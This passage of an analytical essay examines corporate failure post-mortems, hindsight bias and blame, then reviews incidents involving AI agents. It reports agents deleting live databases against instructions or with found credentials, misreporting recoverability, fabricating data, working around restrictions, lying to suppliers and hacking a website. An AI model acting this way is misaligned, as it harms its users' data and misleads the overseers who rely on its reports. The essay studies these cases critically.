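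Customers may also be more forgiving when a firm blames software. In eight experiments for *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi told participants that a brand had caused harm through an error made by either an algorithm or a person. Participants judged the brand less harshly when the algorithm was at fault, because they saw the algorithm as less capable of intention and therefore less responsible. This difference shrank or disappeared when the algorithm seemed human, used machine learning, interacted with customers or did a task requiring subjective judgment.

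Zillow's pricing model used machine learning, so by these results the company should have gained little from blaming the model. Investors were not lenient, and they had reason to be harsher than the participants because Zillow had presented its skill with algorithms as its main advantage over competitors. The algorithm's failure raised doubts about the whole plan, whereas a careless manager would have been easier to replace.

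People can also behave differently when they delegate. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported it themselves. In other versions a machine reported for them, and honesty depended on how they instructed it.

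| How participants instructed the machine | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the roll themselves, without a machine | About 95 percent |
| Wrote exact rules for what to report | About 75 percent |
| Chose examples for it to learn from | About 50 percent |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12 to 16 percent |

Participants who set a goal for the machine could profit from cheating without telling it to lie. Similarly, an executive who demands 5,000 houses a month can later say truthfully that he never told anyone to overpay. This is only an analogy, since the participants knew that a high-profit setting meant cheating, and no one has shown that Zillow's executives expected their target to lead to overpayment.

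### Does blame follow the cheapest prevention?

The SEC's treatment of Knight is the only example in these four cases of blame falling on whoever could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should try to place accident costs on that party, because it then has a reason to take precautions.

The technician at Knight could have prevented the loss by copying the code to one more server, but nobody can eliminate their own mistakes just by deciding to. If a technician misses a server in one installation out of 100, and a second technician would notice nine out of ten such omissions, a second check would reduce the failure rate to one in 1,000 and would take perhaps an hour. Only managers could require that check, or a comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router, so the SEC was right to concentrate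 on the firm's controls.

Zillow's senior managers could have limited the number of unsold houses without a better forecast, though this would have reduced growth somewhat. Barton emphasized the market instead in his explanation. Investors sued senior managers over their statements about the business, so a manager who set no limit but described the business candidly would have faced little risk from such a suit.

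The cheapest precaution is less obvious at Cisco. Shorter commitments would have reduced the surplus, but they might have lost the company sales during the shortages of 2000. Customers could have prevented part of the problem for free by not ordering the same equipment twice, but they had no reason to. Cisco could have discouraged duplicate orders by charging for cancellations. Chambers blamed none of these decisions. Phil Knight blamed i2 for Nike's losses, although Nike was better placed to catch the errors because it held the retailers' advance orders.

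The laws that applied explain who was held formally responsible better than the cost of prevention does. A rule required brokers to have controls that reject duplicate orders, so the SEC could penalize Knight for lacking them. No comparable rule limited how many houses Zillow could buy or how many parts Cisco could order, but the law let investors sue over misleading statements, and they did. Where clients bore the loss, the SEC could also rely on an investment manager's duties to them, and at AXA Rosenberg it penalized the chairman personally.

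One could defend the claim by treating each company as a single party. Knight could have prevented its loss more cheaply than anyone else, and Knight paid for it. On this view it doesn't matter that the loss fell on shareholders, because they appoint the directors, who can insist on better controls. The argument has some force, since a possible $460 million loss is a much stronger incentive than a $12 million penalty.

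The people who choose a company's controls bear only a small part of the loss when those controls fail, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. Suppose a control costs $1 million a year and eliminates a 1-in-200 yearly risk of losing $460 million. It saves the company an average of $2.3 million a year, so it is clearly worth buying. But a manager who owns 1 percent of the shares would gain only about $13,000 a year from it, after their share of its cost. If the expense reduces the manager's annual bonus by more than that, the manager is better off without the control. Fear of dismissal could still persuade the manager to buy it, but three of the four chief executives kept their posts for more than two years after the loss.

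## How far can these post-mortems be trusted?

These post-mortems are fairly reliable about what a system did, because investigators could check that against logs. They are less reliable about what people should have noticed beforehand and which missing control mattered most, because investigators already knew about the loss and seldom looked at firms that had the same weaknesses but lost nothing.

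### Knowing how it ended

The classic evidence on hindsight bias comes from three 1975 experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted in 2003). In the first, students read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence stating which outcome had occurred, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

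On average, students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, people who believed the reported outcome had happened rated it as more likely. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those who believed the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among those who knew no outcome and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

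Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, students had to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. In the third, they had to guess the answers of students who did not know, and the gap was 8.7 points. An investigator who asks what Knight's staff should have seen on August 1 has much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

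Later attempts to repeat the second experiment had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists a success by Chen and colleagues with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect when they pooled all their comparisons. A 2012 review article, also titled *Hindsight Bias*, describes evidence of the bias in fields from labor disputes to medical diagnosis, so it is probably real, but its size is less certain than the 1975 figures suggest.

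Outcome bias is the separate error of judging a decision by its result even when the odds at the time are known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died.

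A later experiment used gambles to rule out the possibility that the decision maker had hidden information. A man gave up a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When the researchers questioned eight participants in the medical experiment, seven agreed that outcomes should not count, but those seven had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes influenced the ratings.

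Baron and Hershey accepted that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a motive to hide it. Zillow has not published its algorithm's prices or the percentages managers added to them, so outsiders can learn something about the quality of its pricing decisions from its losses. The SEC described Knight's controls in detail, and the size of Knight's loss adds little to that description.

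### Were Knight's e-mails a readable warning?

The SEC did not report enough to judge how easy Knight's 97 e-mails were to miss. They arrived over 89 minutes, or about one every 55 seconds, but the SEC did not say how many other automated messages the recipients got that morning, or how often similar bursts had arrived on uneventful days.

If such bursts of e-mail came on 20 mornings a year and only one preceded a serious fault, someone who investigated them all would have found nothing important 19 times out of 20 and would probably have stopped looking. But if nobody at Knight had seen the words "Power Peg" in an e-mail for years, a single message was a strong clue. The SEC's order slightly supports the first possibility. The SEC wrote that staff generally did not review "these types of messages", so they were probably familiar with the type, even if this particular error was new.

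The SEC also worded its order more carefully than its press release. In the order, it called the e-mails "a potential opportunity" to find and fix the problem before trading began, but it dropped the word "potential" in the press release.

Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who observed that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". This is a good defense of Knight's staff before 9:30, when they had no reason to pick these e-mails out from the rest. It is weaker after the market opened, because staff then knew that something was badly wrong and were looking for the cause. Searching their inboxes for the router's name would have turned up 97 messages naming an obsolete function. The staff therefore deserve more criticism for not using the e-mails to diagnose the problem than for not treating them as a warning.

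### Firms with the same gaps that lost nothing

An inquiry usually begins because a firm has lost money, so it cannot show how common the firm's weaknesses are elsewhere. Suppose 900 of 1,000 brokers do not require a second technician to check new code. Even if the check made no difference, about nine in ten brokers with a large loss would lack it. An investigator who studied only the brokers with large losses could mistake the missing check for a cause.

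The same problem affects comparisons between the main cases. Regulators found poor change control at all four firms they investigated. If half of all financial firms have equally poor change control, four firms picked at random would all have it only about 6 percent of the time, so the finding would be striking. If 90 percent of firms have it, all four would have it about 66 percent of the time, and the finding would mean little. The regulators did not estimate how common such poor change control is among financial firms.

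Min and Borch's interviews suggest that kill switches were standard at trading firms, so Knight's lack of any procedure for halting its router seems unusual. No comparable information is available on how many firms lacked a second technician, as Knight did. Citigroup's New York desk had the basket limit that London lacked, so the limit was practical before the loss, but one desk's experience is not enough to tell how much such limits reduce losses.

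Post-mortems may also overstate the importance of precursors. After a disaster, investigators search the firm's past for related incidents, and a large firm will nearly always have some. To tell whether those incidents were warning signs, investigators would need to compare the firm with equally large firms that had similar incidents but no disaster, and incidents at those firms rarely get an inquiry.

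NASA, for example, investigated only briefly after insulating foam broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis in 2002, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. The following January, foam struck the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. A commission then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Because the hazard was the same both times, NASA might have learned most of what the commission found before anyone died if it had investigated Atlantis as thoroughly.

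### Who wrote the account, and why?

Companies, plaintiffs and regulators each have reasons to favor a particular explanation, so a reader can ask whether a statement helps the party that made it. Knight was the SEC's first case under the market access rule, which gave the agency an interest in reading the rule broadly. The SEC claimed that the rule required good procedures for installing code, although the rule's text doesn't mention them, so its claim is partly an argument for that reading.

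Other findings in the order helped Knight. The SEC accepted that Joyce's defective certificate was an honest mistake, and it noted that one of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns. These points are easier to believe because the SEC gained nothing by including them. Zillow likewise gained nothing by admitting that its own price adjustments had overshot, so that admission is more credible than its complaints about an unpredictable market.

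After a settlement, nobody is also obliged to answer the questions that remain, such as why Knight's staff removed the new code from seven working servers. The SEC's order required Knight to hire a consultant, who had to deliver a written report to the firm and the agency's staff. That report may be the most thorough study of Knight's controls, and outsiders may never have read it.

### Where to stop asking why

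Investigators often look for causes by asking "why" repeatedly. The person or organization that seems responsible depends on where they stop.

| Question | Answer | Who looks responsible if the inquiry stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Knight lose the money? | The router kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders | The software |
| Why did the router do that? | One server still had the old code | The technician |
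| Why did nobody notice? | Knight did not require a second check | The router team's managers |
| Why was the old code dangerous? | Knight moved its counter in 2005 without a retest | The programmers of 2005 |
| Why did nothing stop the orders? | No limit could block them | Risk managers |
| Why did reviews miss the gap? | Reviewers listed existing controls and did not look for missing ones | Compliance staff and the chief executive |
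| Why was Knight changing the router that week? | An exchange program started four weeks after the SEC approved it | The exchange and the SEC |

All of these answers are accurate. The SEC's explanation stopped at the reviews, which placed responsibility on the firm and left out the agency's own timetable. Stopping there is defensible, because Knight could presumably have joined the program later. But the SEC was not a neutral judge of whether its timetable belonged in the explanation.

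Dividing Knight's $460 million loss among these causes by percentage makes no sense, because each accounts for most or all of it. There would have been no loss that day if the technician had copied the code or if someone had repaired the counter, and a limit on total positions would have prevented most of the loss.

The board that investigated Columbia found more than one cause, concluding that NASA's culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam". *Self evaluation tool*, by Jones, Frank and colleagues, uses that remark as the starting point for a list of questions for chemical companies. But a broad cause such as culture is much harder to test than a piece of foam or a missing limit.

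### Which findings hold up?

Mechanical explanations can be trusted most, because an engineer can test them by repeating the failure, and hindsight would not affect the result. Someone with Knight's old code could install it on a test server, send it one flagged order and see whether it stopped after filling the order. AXA Rosenberg could run its Optimizer with and without the missing conversion and compare the portfolios.

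Criticism is also fairly trustworthy when it is based on a standard that existed before the loss. For example, the SEC found that Knight lacked the control against duplicate orders that the market access rule required.

Agreement among sources helps only if they are independent. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule* and WilmerHale's note summarize the SEC's order, so they add no evidence about what happened. Summaries can also introduce errors. WilmerHale writes that nobody acted on Knight's e-mails "because" they were not alerts, an explanation the SEC had not given. The New York Times' analysis of trading volume is better support because the newspaper worked from market data and published it more than a year before the order.

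Rivals can serve as a comparison group, as Opendoor did for Zillow. They are most useful for testing an excuse that would apply to the whole market, such as unpredictable prices.

### Post-mortems without blame

Software companies have developed the blameless post-mortem, which is meant to make staff more candid. Its writers identify what contributed to a failure without accusing any person or team of bad conduct. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends deciding in advance which events require one, and suggests triggers that include any loss of data, a long repair time and a failure of monitoring. Some of these events cost little, so the policy also reduces the selection problem by having the firm study near misses as well as disasters.

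The case for withholding blame is that the people closest to a failure know things the logs do not record, and they have a reason to say as little as possible if they expect to be fired. Logs can show when someone at Knight removed the new code, for example, but not what that person believed was wrong.

A blameless post-mortem can also protect people who deserve blame. Its writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions, according to bitmaybewise's summary of Google's approach in *SRE book notes*. That assumption was false at AXA Rosenberg, where the chairman ordered staff to conceal an error. Even when nobody acted in bad faith, writing that "the process lacked a limit" can spare the manager who decided not to add one. Tom argues in *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* that teams must still discuss people's mistakes and look for the reasons behind them.

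A firm can keep much of the benefit by promising not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, and by handling concealment in a separate disciplinary inquiry. The post-mortem should also name the position responsible for each missing control. This protects managers less than it protects technicians, which seems right because managers have more power to change the controls.

The evidence that blamelessness improves reporting is suggestive at best. Google credits blamelessness with making systems more reliable, but bases this on its own experience, without a comparison group. When the management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives how many of their organizations' failures truly deserved blame, they usually said 2 to 5 percent, but they said 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. She concluded that many failures go unreported. That is plausible, but the executives were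 estimating, and nobody counted the missing reports.

A proper test of whether staff report faults candidly would compare their reports with faults found independently in system logs. Counting reports alone can mislead, because the count may rise when staff become more candid. If a firm has 40 faults a year and staff report 10, better candor might raise the number of reports to 30, and the firm would appear to have become three times as dangerous even though it still had 40 faults.

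### Do firms learn from failure?

For *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai analyzed more than 4,600 space launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, but organizations learned little from near misses. According to strategy+business, the researchers estimated that after a year, organizations still had 89 percent of the knowledge gained from a failure but only 34 percent of the knowledge gained from a success.

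*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) casts doubt on how researchers usually measure such learning. They often predict the next result from running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder applied this method to 1,000 random events, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, so that no learning was possible. Past failures still appeared to make new ones less likely.

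The running totals make successes seem to raise the risk of failure, because the total of successes keeps rising between failures and is highest when the next one occurs. Since the true risk never changes, the method offsets this false effect with another, in which past failures seem to make the organization safer.

Bennett and Snyder then examined more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States. They used a method that avoids the problem and found no direct evidence of learning. If the previous patient at a transplant center had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of just over 1 percent. They listed Madsen and Desai's study among those using the usual approach, but did not claim to have refuted it. The launch figures are best read as a sign that organizations may learn from disasters, rather than as a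 measure of how much they remember.

Other research suggests that the lessons fade. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After an error, companies did more safety testing and applied for fewer patents, but this caution declined over time, according to *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016). The researchers blamed staff turnover, new leaders, pressure from investors and complacency after a quiet period. Similarly, investigators of the loss of the shuttle Columbia concluded that NASA had failed to learn from the loss of Challenger 17 years earlier, according to *Organizational Learning at NASA* (Georgetown University Press).

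Knight had applied the lesson of its test-data error too narrowly. Its loss came only about ten months after that error, so forgetting does not explain it well. Zillow avoided repeating its mistake by leaving the business, so its experience is most useful to other firms, which have only the public record to learn from.

### What a trustworthy post-mortem contains

The regulators' notices on Citigroup come closest to this standard, mainly because they follow the order through each control and compare London with New York. A reader should look for:

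- a timeline based on logs, showing what staff could see at each moment and how often they saw similar signals on ordinary days
- criticism that separates standards in force before the loss from ideas that came afterward
- a comparison with a rival, another desk or an earlier period that had the same weakness without the loss
- several causes, with the position that had the authority to correct each one
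- enough data for an outsider to recalculate the loss
- a statement of who commissioned the work, what the parties dispute and what nobody could establish
- a later test of the repairs, using a different fault from the one that caused the loss

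## What have AI agents cost firms so far, and what did the inquiries find?

The accidental losses that firms have publicly linked to AI agents are tiny compared with those at Knight or Zillow. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. In 2025 and 2026, agents deleted the databases of two small businesses, interrupted a service at Amazon and ran up a bill of about $50,000, the largest published figure for any of these accidents. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost about $6.3 billion to theft in an attack that used the exchange's own AI tool.

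No regulator appears to have published findings on any of the accidents. The available reports come from founders who lost data, companies that sell the tools, and journalists. They mostly agree about what each agent did but disagree about who was at fault. Most point to permissions, meaning the accounts, credentials and spending rights that determine what a system can do regardless of its instructions.

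### A freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. The application and its database ran on Replit's platform, and the agent could change both. Lemkin told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the live database, erasing records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

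According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, and it also produced fake data and test results. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that restored earlier versions of the application and the database. Replit did recover the data, according to an interview with its chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, so the lasting cost was probably small.

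Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction to the agent, and no software blocked the command to delete. Knight's $2 million limit on its 33 Account was also not enforced by software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. This change would replace an instruction with a technical barrier, which suggests that Replit accepted at least part of the blame.

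### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent found an access token (a password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database at its cloud provider, Railway.

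PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A single command had deleted the database and the volume's backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Almost all of the cost came from undoing the damage, which no stop procedure could have been fast enough to prevent.

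The OECD's AI-generated summary also mentions significant data loss. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway later helped recover data and improve the safeguards, so the permanent loss may have been smaller than it first appeared.

Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". His own customers had lost service, which gave him a reason to emphasize the vendors' part, but the criticism is plausible. The token's permissions were broad enough to delete live data, and one command could delete the backups too. PocketOS contributed by leaving the token where the agent could read it. A narrower token, a separate backup or a required approval would each have prevented most of the damage, so it makes little sense to blame one company for the loss.

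When someone asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. A language model can write a plausible explanation without a reliable record of what led to its action, and Replit's agent had been wrong about the simpler question of whether its customer could restore a database. The provider's log of commands is much better evidence, but it shows only what the agent did, not why.

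### Amazon's argument over Kiro

Amazon and some of its employees gave conflicting explanations of a service interruption in December 2025. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report. Gizmodo reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, who had broader access than junior staff, and that nobody else had to approve the change.

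Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. No customer contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

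These versions are largely compatible. In both, an engineer's permissions were too broad, and Amazon did not deny that Kiro made the change. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have done the same damage. But the permissions explain only how Kiro could delete the environment, not why it did so when an engineer with the same access might have made a smaller repair.

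Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame "user error". That phrase comes close to making the engineer what Elish called a moral crumple zone. The newspaper's anonymous sources may have had their own complaints, as Amazon had been pressing staff to use Kiro instead of competitors' tools.

After the deletion, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which implies that one engineer could previously have made such a change alone. That supports the employees' account of how the deletion got through. The SEC had criticized Knight for lacking a similar check by a second person.

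Amazon also disputed a press report about several outages of its retail website. The report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, cited a briefing note in which an Amazon executive, Dave Treadwell, said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. In a second statement, Amazon denied introducing such a requirement and said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI.

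In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which seems to conflict with its own description of the advice. The outdated wiki was a fault in the data, like the wrong product dimensions at Target Canada, but the tool turned it into advice that the engineer trusted. Amazon added that its systems had allowed the engineer's error to spread further than it should have.

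Amazon reviews such events through an internal procedure called Correction of Error, and The Decoder mentions an internal post-mortem of the Kiro interruption. If Amazon published that post-mortem, outsiders could check whether Kiro had asked for approval and what the engineer saw before approving.

Developers sometimes publish more about their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) found that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

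### Fifteen thousand small charges

An agent can also cost a firm money without breaking anything. A report by Google Cloud and its security subsidiary Mandiant describes an accounting agent that ran up a bill of about $50,000 by making more than 15,000 requests to services that charge for each use. The average request cost about $3.30, so a limit on the price of each request would probably not have prevented this. Knight's unwanted trades were also individually unremarkable, averaging about 100 shares each.

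Even at one call every six seconds, the agent would make 15,000 calls in about 25 hours. Google sells both cloud services and advice on securing them, so the case is better evidence that such bills occur than of how common they are.

A firm that watches only its spending may notice a runaway agent too late. On Amazon's cloud service, an activity log records each call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later (InfoQ, 2026), when most of the money has gone. InfoQ was discussing a $14,000 bill that followed the theft of an access key, but the same delay applies to an agent stuck in a loop. Late feedback was also the most common fault in the older cases, although at Zillow the feedback took months.

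### The theft at Binance

Binance's loss belongs in a separate category because attackers directed the events. In its first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of October 30, 2026, Binance estimated the total impact at around $6.3 billion and suggested that the attackers might have got in through one engineer's laptop. The statement did not mention AI. Four days later, the company published an incident report saying that the attackers had spent five months gaining access to employees' computers and had then used an internal AI tool to reach the exchange's wallet systems.

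The tool evidently had wide access. The attackers used it and one engineer's computer to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. Public accounts of the report do not list the tool's permissions, so it is unclear whether it had its own special credentials or used the engineer's.

*Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, later said the company had loosened some employees' permissions during that year's push to adopt AI. This does not establish that the loosened permissions let the thieves in. But Binance responded by restricting staff to the information they need for their jobs and inviting three outside companies to audit its security. Their findings would be valuable because Binance has so far been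 the main investigator of its own failure.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's AI. The attackers' other steps, including their use of an overly broad permission to deploy software, needed no AI model. Segal sells security software, but this comment does not obviously help him sell it. If he is right, narrower permissions for the tool would have removed one route of attack, but attackers who had already worked for months might have found another. Counting the full $6.3 billion as a cost of AI would therefore be misleading.

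The final loss is also uncertain. By November 3, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. If Binance recovered all of that, it would still lose about $3.45 billion, more than seven times Knight's loss. It promised to cover customers' losses from an emergency fund and its own money. By October 31, it had replenished 98 percent of the affected assets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

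### Agents in charge of a shop

Controlled trials reveal more than accidents about how agents handle money, because researchers record the successes as well as the failures. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work.

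The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent gave discounts to employees who asked for them and sold metal cubes at a loss. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. Like the owners who sold houses to Zillow, its customers accepted the offers that were too generous. These customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the agent, so ordinary shoppers might have exploited it less.

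In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran shops in several offices, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to better tools and procedures, such as requiring the agent to check a supplier's price and delivery time before quoting its own price. A second agent acting as chief executive helped much less, because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. It probably shared the weaknesses of the agent it supervised, much as two of Citigroup's checks failed together because they relied on the same price data.

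The agent's improvement did not hold up with all customers. Late that year, the Wall Street Journal let a version of it run a vending machine in its newsroom. Reporters persuaded the agent to give stock away, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

Andon Labs also runs simulations, so it can repeat the same test many times. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent orders goods from suppliers, restocks the machine and sets prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished five runs with an average net worth of about $2,218, while a human who tried it once reached $844.

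The same model's runs varied widely around that average, and the worst ended at $476, less than it had started with. In one run the agent wrongly concluded that its business had closed, treated the $2 daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. A firm that tested this agent only once might have found it excellent or useless at running the business.

A harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year and includes some suppliers who try to overcharge. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 started with the same $500 and ended with an average of about $8,000. Andon Labs also found that it had promised refunds it did not pay and given suppliers false information to get lower prices. In a real shop, the unpaid refunds would have been a debt that the bank balance did not show, and they might have led to a lawsuit.

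### Who answers for an agent's acts?

The few relevant rulings hold firms to what their automated systems say and agree to. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that a firm had authorized to issue refunds.

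Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two automated systems can form a contract even if no person at either firm has reviewed it. A firm whose agent orders too many goods therefore can't escape the contract just because no human approved it.

A firm might still argue that the contract was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered that argument in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a customer's trading program sold currency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with the customer. To decide whether the customer had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what the program's author had known when writing it.

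That question made sense because the program always responded to the same inputs in the same way. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because the developer cannot list in advance the deals it might make. A court might look instead at what the firm knew when it gave the agent its instructions and permissions, but that is a guess about future law.

The clearest official US statement so far is a speech by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Ferguson rejected the idea of treating agents as independent actors. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", so Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects firms to need detailed logs of who authorized a task and what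 limits applied.

Ferguson's remarks do not bind a court, and he said it was not yet time for new legislation. His comparison also leaves out hard cases such as PocketOS, where nobody told the agent to delete a storage volume. Three companies had each supplied part of what made the deletion possible, and calling the agent a tool does not settle which of them should pay. Brinsa argues that responsibility will fall on the people who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence, but these may be different people at different firms.

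The FTC also appears to have recently focused more on what companies claim about their products than on what the products do. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described a "dual approach" in which the agency had cut back on cases about the capabilities of AI products but still pursued companies for deceiving consumers. Ferguson had dissented in 2024 from an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency later withdrew the order. A vendor that exaggerated its agent's safeguards might therefore face more legal risk than one that described them honestly but whose agent deleted a database. The investors' suits against Knight and Zillow were also about the companies' statements.

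In the summer of 2026, OpenAI failed to properly isolate some of its agents, and they hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The FTC then opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The agency plans to seek information and testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The investigation doesn't itself establish wrongdoing, and it concerns developers, so it may do little to clarify the position of firms that buy agents.

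Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that AI agents do not act independently of their creators, but that hacking laws are badly suited to holding anyone liable for what agents do. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies to a person who accesses a computer "intentionally", so a company whose agent breaks into a system while doing another task can say that nobody intended it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers such agents, and members of Congress are drafting bills.

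In a dispute between a firm and its vendor, the contract usually matters more than any of this. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer has paid over a recent period. If an agent costs $40 a month and the cap is 12 months' fees, the customer can recover at most $480, however much data the agent destroyed. A court might refuse to enforce the cap in a case of gross negligence, but a small company would have to pay for the lawsuit first.

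No court appears to have ruled on who should pay for the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS. Suing would be awkward in both cases because Replit and Railway helped restore the data, which removed much of the loss their customers could have claimed.

### How small are the losses really?

The table covers the accidents and the first Project Vend trial. The right-hand column matters most for judging the evidence, because every account comes from someone with an interest in the explanation or from a source that outsiders cannot question.

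| Case | What the agent could do | Known cost | Main source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Change an application and its live database | Unknown, data recovered | Lemkin and Replit |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Whatever the engineer's role allowed | Unknown, 13-hour interruption | Amazon and anonymous employees |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Use a token that could delete live storage | Unknown, 30-hour outage | Crane |
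| Accounting agent | Make paid calls | About $50,000 | Google Cloud and Mandiant |
| Project Vend, 2025 | Buy stock and set prices | More than $200 | Anthropic |

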